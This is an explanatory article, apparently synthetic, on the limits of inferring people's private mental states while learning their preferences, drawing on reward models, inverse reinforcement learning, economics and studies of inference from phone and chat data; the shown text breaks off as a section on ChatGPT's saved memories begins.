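# Limits on inferring people's private mental states while learning their preferences

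## What does learning preferences have to do with private mental states?

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence that works out what people want so that a system can act on it. Recommender systems do this to pick the next video, and chat assistants do it to decide how long, formal or blunt a reply should be. A preference here means what a person would choose on reflection, which can differ from what they choose when tired. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a system has to estimate them from a person's words and behaviour. These also contain clues to the person's other mental states, including beliefs, feelings, intentions, memories and lasting dispositions such as shyness. A system that gets better at estimating preferences will often get better at estimating these states too, and sometimes it cannot do one without the other.

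### A sick-leave email

A woman wakes up ill and asks a chat assistant to help her write to her manager. She mentions that she has a fever again and that she can still send the client handoff tonight. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a tool that lists what a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can infer about people from their own chats. The tool infers from her two remarks that she may feel work pressure while sick, with 78% confidence, and that she may have an ongoing health problem. A model could also guess her role at work and how she gets on with her manager, though she described neither.

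She asked for a short email requesting a day off. Suppose she turns down a breezy draft and picks an apologetic one. The assistant can conclude that she prefers a deferential tone, at least with this reader. She apologises for having a fever and offers to work through it, perhaps because she believes her manager resents absence or will doubt that she is ill, but she never voiced that belief. The number of redrafts and the repeated apologies might also suggest how anxious she is. The assistant might even guess from the word "again" what the illness is, perhaps a lingering infection or something chronic. An illness is not a mental state, but her fear of it would be, and so would her wish to keep it from her employer.

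Each of these conclusions is more intimate than the last, but not always more useful. Knowing the tone she likes improves the email. Knowing what she believes about the manager also helps, because one sentence about the client may work better than three apologies. Her anxiety matters for the email's most important decision, whether to offer any work at all. A conscientious person who feels well enough may want to include that offer, while a frightened person may write the same request and wish a day later that someone had suggested leaving it out. To serve both well, the assistant must either ask or infer which one it is helping. The diagnosis adds almost nothing, since a request for one day off rarely needs one.

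### Records and inferences

Monteiro and colleagues build their tool around the difference between a record, which is something the user stated, and an inference, which is a conclusion that goes beyond it. In one of their examples, the record is a woman's message, "Woke up with a fever again", and the inference is that she "may have an ongoing health problem". In another, the record is that someone works as a software engineer at Google, and the inference is that they probably earn between $180,000 and $250,000 a year. The tool first extracts facts from a user's messages, then combines them with general knowledge to produce claims about the user, each with a confidence score and a link to the messages behind it.

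An inference can be false even when every record behind it is true. The engineer, for example, might work part-time. Anyone can check a record against the chat it came from, but checking an inference means looking outside the chat. If the inference is about a mental state, often only the person herself can be asked, and she may not know or may not want to say.

Making an inference is separate from storing it. A company can save an inference in a database, where it looks just like a record, but a model can also form one while writing a reply and not keep it. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. A rule like this limits what the product retains, but doesn't address what the model infers while drafting the email, with the fever and the handoff both in its input.

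It is uncertain how much a commercial assistant actually infers at that point. Monteiro and colleagues instructed a model to draw inferences, and they caution that the results do not show how deployed products represent their users. Their example shows only what could be concluded from her messages, but that is enough to raise the problem.

### How systems learn what people want

The most direct way to learn someone's preferences is to ask. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, the assistant should ask a clarifying question when a user's intent is unclear. It should also skip trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, because constant questioning wears people out. Asking can still involve inference. The question "Are you worried that your manager won't believe you?" already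 includes a guess about the user's state of mind, while "Formal or friendly?" does not.

Developers also learn from comparisons. They show a person two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and collect a large number of such judgments from many people. With these they train a separate program, a reward model, to give every reply a numerical score, adjusting it until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. A common formula ties the scores to the choices:

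P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, a person has an even chance of picking A. The chance is about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and about 95% if it scores three points higher. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

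A reward model of this kind is a human model, since it predicts what people approve of, but it is not a user model. It pools its raters' judgments and contains no information about the woman with the fever. An assistant can learn from it that sick-leave emails should be brief and polite, but not that she grovels to this manager and regrets it. Developers could apply the same method to one person's choices, and the scores would then describe that person.

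The formula also assumes that people usually pick what they prefer and that their mistakes are random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that human errors are often systematic. For instance, people choose differently depending on how the options are framed, and they weigh losses differently from gains. The objection applies well beyond reward models, because much of the field treats behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a single score.

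That assumption matters most when a system learns by watching people. Recommender systems often treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one they find most rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions. Both face what *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, calls the inversion problem, in which the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. In the chapter's hypothetical example, the owner of a smart pantry takes the Doritos whenever they are there. The pantry's software infers that he prefers Doritos, when he may prefer healthier food and give in to habit. In a real example, doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so a system that treated every prescription alike would learn the effects of fatigue as though they were medical judgment.

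The people who compare replies for reward models get tired too. One of the chapter's remedies is to treat each rater's state, including fatigue, as a hidden variable that developers could estimate and correct for, so that the system learns the rater's preferences more accurately. But raters who agreed to compare texts may not have agreed to have their alertness continually estimated.

The woman's apologetic draft has the same ambiguity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. If she apologises because she fears this manager, she will probably want a different tone with a colleague, but if she is simply courteous, she will want the same tone with everyone. To tell which is true, a system would need to know her reasons, which are mental states. If it has learned only "prefers apologetic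 emails", it may write apologetically where she does not want it to.

Memory gives an assistant more evidence about a user than a single conversation does. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources that ChatGPT can use to personalise a reply, including past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may omit details that the system can still use. Much of this is harmless. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said she likes Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. But if the same function draws on three sick-leave emails from one year, ChatGPT has evidence of a pattern that no single email shows.

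This behavior is intended. The *Model Spec* directs the assistant to look past the literal wording of a request to the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" behind it, using the user's history where available. The same passage sets a limit: if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may advise her but must not message the peer on its own. This restricts how the assistant acts on what it infers about the situation, but does little to restrict how much it infers.

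### When a conclusion is out of place

Most people can feel that some of these inferences would be fine and others would not. Secrecy does not explain the difference well, since the woman has already told the assistant about her fever. The most useful account is contextual integrity, a theory from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning flow that follows the legitimate norms of its social setting. For example, tenants lose no privacy when they show landlords their finances, because the setting calls for it.

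Five parameters describe an information flow: the sender, the subject (the person the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. In an example from *Aggregation*, a fitness tracker may properly send a runner's heart rate to her coach to plan her training, but it breaks the norms of the setting if it sends the same data to an advertising network. The chapter attributes the difference to the transmission principle, but the recipient has changed too, and either change alone would make this a new flow that needs its own judgment.

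In the sick-leave case, the woman is both sender and subject. The recipients are the assistant and, through it, the company that runs it. The type of information is a symptom, and the transmission principle is something like "use this to write my email". *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) notes that other people a user writes about become subjects too. An inference that the woman is afraid of her manager is also, indirectly, a claim about how the manager treats staff.

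Her anxiety fits the scheme less neatly, because she never sent that information; the recipient inferred it. Nissenbaum compares such cases to a food chain, in which an analyst derives "higher" data from "lower" data. She rejects the assumption, which companies tend to make, that if they may hold the lower data, they may also hold whatever they infer from it. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which analysed shopping records to identify pregnant customers. Norms about who may know what toiletries a customer buys do not automatically cover who may know that she is pregnant. If the norms for one kind of data do extend to the other, there is a case for applying the stricter norms about pregnancy to the toiletries as well. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) extends the point to assistants with long-term memory, arguing that privacy must also be judged after collection, because a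 system may later infer something from the information or use it in another setting.

Contextual integrity works best where a setting has settled norms, and talking to an AI assistant has few. *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary of the theory by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, distinguishes information flows that conform to a norm, flows that breach one, and flows for which no norm exists. In the last two cases, someone has to evaluate who gains and loses by the practice, how it affects values such as autonomy and fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A close friend may notice that the woman is frightened and say so, but a payroll clerk who did the same would be out of line. An assistant can fill either role, often in the same chat window, so contextual integrity can guide an evaluation of its inferences but can't yet determine which ones are appropriate.

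An inference that helps a system serve someone may be one that person would not have allowed. An assistant that infers the woman's anxiety can suggest dropping the offer to work that night, and she may be glad of the suggestion. But if asked beforehand, she might have refused to let software assess how frightened she is of her manager. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, since participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues judged some inferences correct and still did not want the system to have them. A system that never infers her anxiety avoids that intrusion, but it also drafts an email in which she promises to work despite her fever.

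## Can a system learn what people want without modelling their minds?

Software can predict what people will do without a theory of why they do it. A video site with records of a billion clicks can forecast the next one from patterns alone, and if the site's owner only wants clicks, that is enough. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that this method fails when the aim is to give people what they want. That aim requires working back from behaviour to a mental state that nobody has measured, which is the inversion problem. More data of the same kind improves the predictions but does little to help with this inference, which requires some knowledge of how minds produce behaviour.

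They compare learning what people want to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see the sea around her and has only the times at which echoes return. She can convert those times into distances because the speed of sound in water depends in known ways on temperature, pressure and salinity. Clicks and purchases also need a model that relates them to what people want, but it is tempting to think they can be interpreted without one.

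### The pantry and the radiologist

In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a smart pantry that overstocks Doritos, the owner had managed his weakness for crisps by keeping a few small bags in the house and never buying large ones. The pantry's software registers that every bag disappears, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those. Nobody is trying to exploit him, since in the example the manufacturer profits only if owners still like the pantry in the long run. The software predicts his eating very well, but he would be unlikely to pay to keep it. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can hope to measure his true preferences directly.

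Their other main case is a program that reads X-rays. Its developers rarely know each patient's actual condition, so they train it to predict what radiologists said about past images. As with tired doctors' prescriptions, the program also learns the errors radiologists make when tired. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also lean towards finding disease after a run of clean images, as if a positive one were due. To separate a radiologist's expertise from her tiredness, developers would need to know how long she had been working when she read each image. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no medical program that corrected for fatigue in this way, and they believed that developers typically did not collect data on hours worked.

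The pantry example is invented, but there is field evidence from social media. A Facebook audit that shares two authors with the paper compared Newsfeed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Newsfeed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content, and when asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The friend suggestions did not show the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people scroll almost automatically, which is when stereotypes have the most effect, but think before adding a friend.

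The two Facebook products differ in other ways, so the audit alone could not establish the cause. The explanation is more credible because, in a laboratory experiment, people using a mock recommender seemed to show more bias under time pressure. But correcting the feed would itself intrude on privacy, because Facebook would have to collect the race or religion of the friends who post.

### Economics without minds

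Many economists would answer that they don't need to study the mind. In 1938, Paul Samuelson argued for building the theory of the consumer on choices, an approach known as revealed preference. If a shopper takes tea when coffee costs the same, she reveals that she prefers tea, and nobody has to ask whether tea makes her happy. As long as her choices never run in a circle (tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, cocoa over tea), an economist can summarise them by giving each drink a number such that she always takes the available drink with the highest number. These numbers need not represent anything she feels.

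Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a radical form of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), who disagree with them, explain in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the view accepts only people's choices as evidence for or against an economic theory. It therefore treats two theories that predict the same choices as the same theory, even if they describe the mind differently. It also holds that economists should build theories to represent choices, ideally as the maximising of some quantity. Gul and Pesendorfer distrust economists who judge people's welfare by anything other than what people choose.

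In a passage that Econlib (2006) reprints, Gul and Pesendorfer say they think it is absurd to use brain science to refute an economic theory, since the two fields answer different questions. If drug addicts turned out to buy drugs with perfect consistency, as if they were maximising something, it would be just as absurd to conclude that the limbic system, a region of the brain, does not exist.

Relying on revealed preference, meaning what people choose, is sensible for forecasting. A supermarket that wants to know how many crisps it will sell after a price rise gains little from studying its customers' regrets. The approach also limits what a system infers about people. An automated pantry that used only revealed preference would never infer that its owner has a weakness.

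The critics reply that the division is less clear than it looks. Econlib's blogger points out that economists make assumptions about how people judge probabilities and psychologists test those assumptions, so experimental evidence against them is a problem for economists. Dietrich and List distinguish the evidence for a theory from its subject. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, adds that past choices are a poor guide to how people will respond to a product unlike anything they have bought before, and a regulator may have to decide before anyone has bought it. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that ordinary economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

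A strict follower of Gul and Pesendorfer can record that the pantry's owner orders small bags on Sunday and empties whatever is in the cupboard on Wednesday, since both are choices. A consistent theory might even predict both. But it would give no reason to stock the pantry for Sunday's order rather than Wednesday's appetite. Someone trying to serve the owner needs such a reason, though someone forecasting sales doesn't.

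### Working backwards from behaviour

People often explain one another's actions by what they want and believe. Dietrich and List describe a man, Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants a cappuccino and believes that Starbucks has coffee and the office does not. Psychologists call the ability to explain people this way theory of mind, and inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical version of it. The system calculates what someone wants from what they did, using a model of how wants and beliefs lead to action.

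The standard set-up has a list of situations, or states, s, and a list of actions, a. For each action in each state there are probabilities of what happens next. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, and the value Q(s, a) adds to that score the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible from then on. The system does not see R. It sees how often the person takes each action, and it has to assume a link between the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list noisily rational choice among the most common assumptions:

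P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best action more reliably. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the formula developers use to train reward models from comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the observed choices and searches for an R that would make them likely.

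Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the two fields together. Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of economics that estimates people's preferences and beliefs from sequences of decisions. It assumes that people always take the best action, for reasons that include some the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a change of mood. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the probabilities given above. Inverse reinforcement learning instead attributes the randomness to the way the person chooses. Suppose the pantry's owner leaves the crisps alone one evening in ten. The economic explanation is that he had some reason not to want them that night, while under inverse reinforcement learning he may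 have wanted them and chosen imperfectly. The formula fits both explanations equally well, but they have different implications for whether he would have been glad of a reminder.

Both fields also face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some differences between these functions are harmless, since doubling all the rewards or adding ten to each doesn't change how courses of action rank. The problem is worse if the system assumes that people always choose optimally, because a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good and therefore explains any behaviour.

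Noise in people's choices helps a system learn their preferences. A commuter who takes the bus 90% of the time and one who takes it 55% of the time have the same favourite, but the frequencies indicate how much worse each finds the alternative. Skalse and Abate show that if people really are noisily rational, and the system has the other details right, it will learn a reward function that ranks every course of action as the person does. This holds even if the system has the wrong β, since that only stretches or shrinks the reward scale. But the guarantee requires the person to be noisily rational, and the pantry's owner is not.

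### Nine evenings in ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pantry compares two hypotheses about its owner. Under the first, he likes crisps. Eating them is worth 2.2 points more to him than leaving them, so with β at 1 the formula gives a 90% chance that he eats them on any evening. Under the second, he would rather not eat them. Eating is worth 1 point less to him than abstaining, but seeing the bag pushes his choice 3.2 points towards eating without changing what he wants. The total is again 2.2, so the chance is again 90%.

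The pantry updates the odds between the two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that each assigned to what happened. If he eats the crisps, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.9, and if he leaves them, it is 0.1 to 0.1. Both ratios equal one, so the odds are unchanged even after a thousand evenings. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, points out that data never shift the relative probability of two theories that predict the same data. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. It matters for the pantry, which has to decide what to buy, because the right purchase depends on which hypothesis is true.

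Now suppose the owner can also order in advance, on a Sunday, when no crisps are in sight. A man who simply likes crisps might choose small bags with probability 0.2, and a man who is trying to protect himself from them might do so with probability 0.8. Each small-bag order multiplies the odds in favour of temptation by four. After three such orders, a pantry that started with even odds reaches 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. One that started with odds of 1 to 10 reaches 6.4 to 1, or about 86%.

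The arithmetic assumes that the three orders are separate decisions. If he set up one order and let it repeat, the second and third add almost no evidence and the odds stay near 4 to 1. Other explanations could also fit equally well. For example, if he buys small bags because opened crisps go stale, that might also predict each order with probability 0.8, and Sunday's orders would not show whether he was avoiding stale crisps or temptation.

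Still, the pantry will probably serve him better now, because it stops sending large bags and keeps only a few small ones. In the process it has inferred that he has trouble controlling his eating, which he never told it and might not tell a friend. The grounds for that inference came from three grocery orders, not from the nine hundred emptied bags.

### Telling what someone wants from how they err

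The figures 0.2 and 0.8 came from the view that someone ordering calmly in advance is more likely to act on what he wants than someone with an open bag in front of him. That view did not come from the owner's behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a very powerful system could not learn such a view from behaviour alone, and argue that adding a general preference for simple explanations is not enough either.

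They split a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They then generously assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. In the pantry example, that includes every Sunday order and every Wednesday binge.

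Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the behaviour observed. The owner might love crisps, hate them or care only about the colour of the bag, and in each case some way of making decisions would lead him to act as he does.

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three silly explanations are very short by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another gives him a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, which makes him perfectly rational. The last reverses both parts, so that he hates everything he does and always picks what he hates most. A few extra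 lines can turn a program for the person's behaviour into any of these. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation must be able to generate the behaviour.

The reversal is a bigger problem when applied to a good explanation. If we flip the sign of the rewards in the true account of the owner, and also make his planner pursue the opposite of whatever rewards it receives, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether he wants the crisps or dreads them.

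Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, because it must contain a detailed catalogue of human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how much stronger, and for whom. Their results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation had a one-character name, though this would help only people who already knew the explanation.

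People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. A system needs some of the same assumptions before it can infer from its data what anyone wants. A language model has presumably absorbed many of them from human writing, in which people constantly explain one another, but they are still assumptions, and not everybody makes the same ones. One study found systematic differences between Americans' and Indians' explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about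 gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

In the pantry case, the assumption that calm choices count for more is probably right for most people, but it can fail. The owner might order small bags because relatives have shamed him about his weight, and on reflection he might wish he could enjoy his crisps in peace. A designer could not tell this from the orders, so one who treats his Sunday choices as what he really wants is making a judgment about what is good for people as well as about psychology.

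### Slightly wrong assumptions

If a system must assume something about how people decide, even a small mistake in that assumption can lead to large errors in the preferences it learns. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that a system with even a slightly wrong value for a person's discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is large on this scale. The result holds for both perfectly and noisily rational choice.

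A tiny error can do this because rewards may contain parts that cancel. Imagine that the owner gains 90 points on the day his cupboard becomes full and loses 100 the next day, when it stops being full. If he values tomorrow's points at 90% of today's, the loss is worth 90 now and the two cancel. He behaves the same with or without them, so a system that assumes 90% has no way to detect them and no need to. But if he really values tomorrow's points at 95%, the loss is worth 95 and he is 5 points worse off with every refill. If the rewards were 9,000 and 10,000 points instead, he would be 500 worse off. The mistake can be arbitrarily large because the cancelling parts can be any size.

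Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the system's assumptions about what an action will lead to. A person's beliefs matter here because the person may not know what the system knows. Suppose the office installed a free coffee machine yesterday and Franz has not heard. If a system models the machine correctly but assumes Franz knows about it, it will take his walking past as evidence that he dislikes coffee.

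Small errors in recording behaviour also cause trouble. A person who faintly likes crisps may eat them on 50.25% of evenings, and one who faintly dislikes them on 49.75%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 evenings, more than a century. Mistaking one for the other may be harmless if the person hardly cares. But a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly produces the same frequencies, so the system cannot distinguish him from someone who hardly cares.

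These worst-case results do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate allow that ruling out strange reward functions in advance might avoid some errors, as long as the true function is not ruled out by accident. Inverse reinforcement learning has also worked well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used it on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%, and they believe it is the largest published application of the method.

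More accurate models of human psychology also seem to help. Skalse and Abate's longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reviews attempts to replace the standard assumptions with more realistic ones. Some researchers have modelled people who discount the future unevenly. Kleinberg and colleagues give the classic example of someone who takes $5 today over $10 tomorrow, yet would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 the day before. A constant discount factor cannot produce that switch. The pantry's owner makes a similar switch when he plans for small bags and then finishes a large one. Another team tested many psychological models and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. Researchers who tried to have the system learn the model of human behaviour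 from data ran into serious practical difficulties.

### People in general, or this person

The assumption does not have to be about the individual. A system can use general claims about people, such as that they discount the future unevenly, tire over a shift or take whatever is in front of them, without concluding anything about a particular person. Search engines have done so for years. People click on results near the top of the page partly because they stop reading early, so a raw count of clicks overstates how much they prefer those results. Researchers measured this effect by tracking people's eyes, and developers then improved their rankings by allowing for it. The correction relies on a claim about attention, which is a mental process, but it does not require working out whether a given user is lazy or in a hurry.

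Preferences can be modelled at that level too. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car buyers that estimated consumers' preferences under the country's very high taxes on new cars, to predict the effects of different taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. A finance ministry could act on that finding without learning why any particular person kept an old car. This is still a human model, which some safety researchers would prefer to keep out of powerful systems, though it does not model any particular person.

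Kleinberg and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to build such knowledge. A company can survey a small sample of users about what they really want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the pattern to everyone else. In their example, a survey might show that 50-year-old pantry owners strongly regret eating more than a few Doritos a week, while 18-year-old school athletes feel less torn. But when the company applies this pattern to a particular 50-year-old, it is guessing about his regrets, and the guess may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues hope to fit the inversion to each person, but they say no method for doing so exists yet.

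The pantry's owner can get much of the benefit from a simpler rule: follow what customers order in advance and ignore how fast the food disappears. The designers would still be relying on the assumption about calm choices that produced the 0.2 and the 0.8, but the pantry would send small bags because he ordered them, without calculating any odds about his self-control. Anyone who read his orders could still draw conclusions about his self-control, and the rule doesn't help a customer who is just as tempted but never orders ahead. To help that customer, the pantry would have to ask him or look for signs of regret.

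## How much can be inferred about one person, and how accurately?

Researchers have tested how well software can infer people's feelings, beliefs and traits from walking routes, phone sensors, chat logs and the notes that assistants keep about their users. The results range from barely better than guessing to impressive. They vary partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers checked the answers against different standards, since nobody can look up a person's true state of mind.

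### Beliefs from walking routes

Researchers can check inferred beliefs in a simulation, because its programmers decide what each simulated person believes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations, four for each of six kinds of activity. Every destination was open, but a pedestrian could wrongly believe that some were closed. On each trip, the pedestrian picked an activity, chose a place for it that they believed was open, and walked there by roughly the shortest path.

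One system received ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. From these it estimated what he liked, which places he thought were closed and where he was heading. The designers expected a change of habit to be the main clue to a false belief. For example, if he had recently stopped going to a café he used to visit often, he might think it had shut.

The system predicted destinations better than one that used only the current route. The researchers could also edit its estimates. When they changed a pedestrian's estimated beliefs so that he thought a place was closed, the predicted chance that he would go there fell, though "in a complex way".

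The system was trained using the pedestrians' true beliefs, which aren't available for real people. A real man might have stopped going to the café because coffee upsets his stomach or because he quarrelled with the owner, but the simulation included no such reasons. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, nobody can tell whether a system is inferring beliefs or has found a pattern of behaviour that goes along with them. The simulation also supplied the assumption that people walk sensibly towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this sort of assumption cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

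### Mood from a phone

Researchers studying real people usually settle for asking them how they feel and testing whether software can predict the answer. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students in Los Angeles who had mild to severe symptoms of depression. Typically about every ten days, for up to 40 weeks, the students took an online test that scored their depression from 0 to 100. Meanwhile, an app recorded their location, screen use, calls and texts. The researchers turned these records into 1,325 measures, trained models on the first 70% of each student's scores and predicted the rest.

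A single model for all the students explained less than 5% of the variation in their scores. Adding each student's usual level to the model raised this to 30 to 46%. A separate model for each student explained 37 to 66%. Personal models did better partly because the same behaviour went with different moods in different people. One student's movements became more varied as depression worsened (a correlation of 0.40), while another's became less varied (−0.59). Across the whole group, no measure correlated with depression more strongly than 0.07.

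The study's best-known result is that the personal models explained over 80% of the variation up to three weeks ahead. For that figure, the researchers drew a smooth curve through each student's test scores and predicted the curve. They regard the curve as closer to the student's underlying mood, but it is also easier to predict. When they instead carried each score forward unchanged until the next test, the personal models explained 37%. Much of what the models explained was the student's usual level. Compared with a baseline that used only this level and the day of the study, adding phone data cut the average percentage error by about two-thirds but raised the explained variation by only 7.1%.

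Two smaller studies from 2026 were less encouraging. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, analysed phone and smartwatch data from 11 patients with recurrent depression, who rated their symptoms every evening for up to a year. The benchmark was to guess each patient's past average every day. Linear models beat it for eight of the 11, by between 0.05 and 1.23 points on a scale from 0 to 20. More flexible models also beat it for eight, but not the same eight. No patient's model met the accuracy threshold the researchers had set in advance, so they tested instead whether the models beat the average at all. For four patients, taking account of gaps in the data noticeably improved the predictions, so the fact that someone isn't wearing their watch can help predict their symptoms.

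In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) tracked 24 students for up to a year. A general model of how behaviour relates to mood and stress transferred poorly to new data. The best model combined group and individual patterns, but most of its predictive power came from the label that identified the student. This means it had mostly learned which students tend to be sad or stressed, and much less about when they felt that way.

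These studies suggest that a company with only a stranger's phone data could infer little about her mood. The better systems first needed her to report her feelings many times. People who have already kept a mood diary in an app have less protection. Phanord and colleagues describe a plan to train models on such reports and then rely increasingly on the sensors.

### What chat logs give away

Text gives a system more to infer from than location data does, because people explain themselves in writing. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit users' public posts. Zaman and Garimella (2026) describe the accuracy of those inferences as high in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They tested how much a model can still infer from private chats after the obvious identifying details are removed.

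Researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who stated their age bracket, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. The researchers removed the messages in which users described themselves, then had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model, guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the evidence about country and gender.

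None of these facts is a mental state, but the errors show how a model fills gaps in its evidence. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes. It treated technical topics as evidence of being male, technical skill of being Western, fluent English of being American and contemporary interests of being young. As a result, it classified half the women as men, misplaced about half the Pakistanis and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. A model that uses stereotypes to guess someone's gender probably also uses them to guess their mood, where mistakes are harder to detect.

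Chats about mental health contain more direct evidence. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, created 240 such conversations without real patients. One language model played a person whose details came from an American health survey, and another played a supportive chatbot. They instructed the first model to talk casually and treat personal details as private. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to fill in 21 attributes, including age, occupation, severity of depression and use of medication.

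It could recover 33 to 41% of each profile, or roughly seven to nine attributes. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most private. Short conversations and conversations with less distressed people were not clearly safer.

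The accuracy figures exclude every attribute the model did not attempt. Allowing three guesses also makes it easy to be right about attributes with few possible values, such as sex. The larger uncertainty comes from using one language model to write the clues and another to interpret them. Both may have learned the same conventional idea of how a depressed person talks, and real people may not talk that way. Wang and colleagues compared their conversations with real counselling transcripts and found a similar overall amount of disclosure. This supports the view that the simulated people revealed a realistic amount, but it does not show that their hints related to their condition in a realistic way.

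### The notes ChatGPT kept

These experiments measure what a system could infer if asked. Saved memories are evidence of what a commercial assistant has concluded and kept. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT data that 80 people, most of them in the United States and Europe, requested and donated. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

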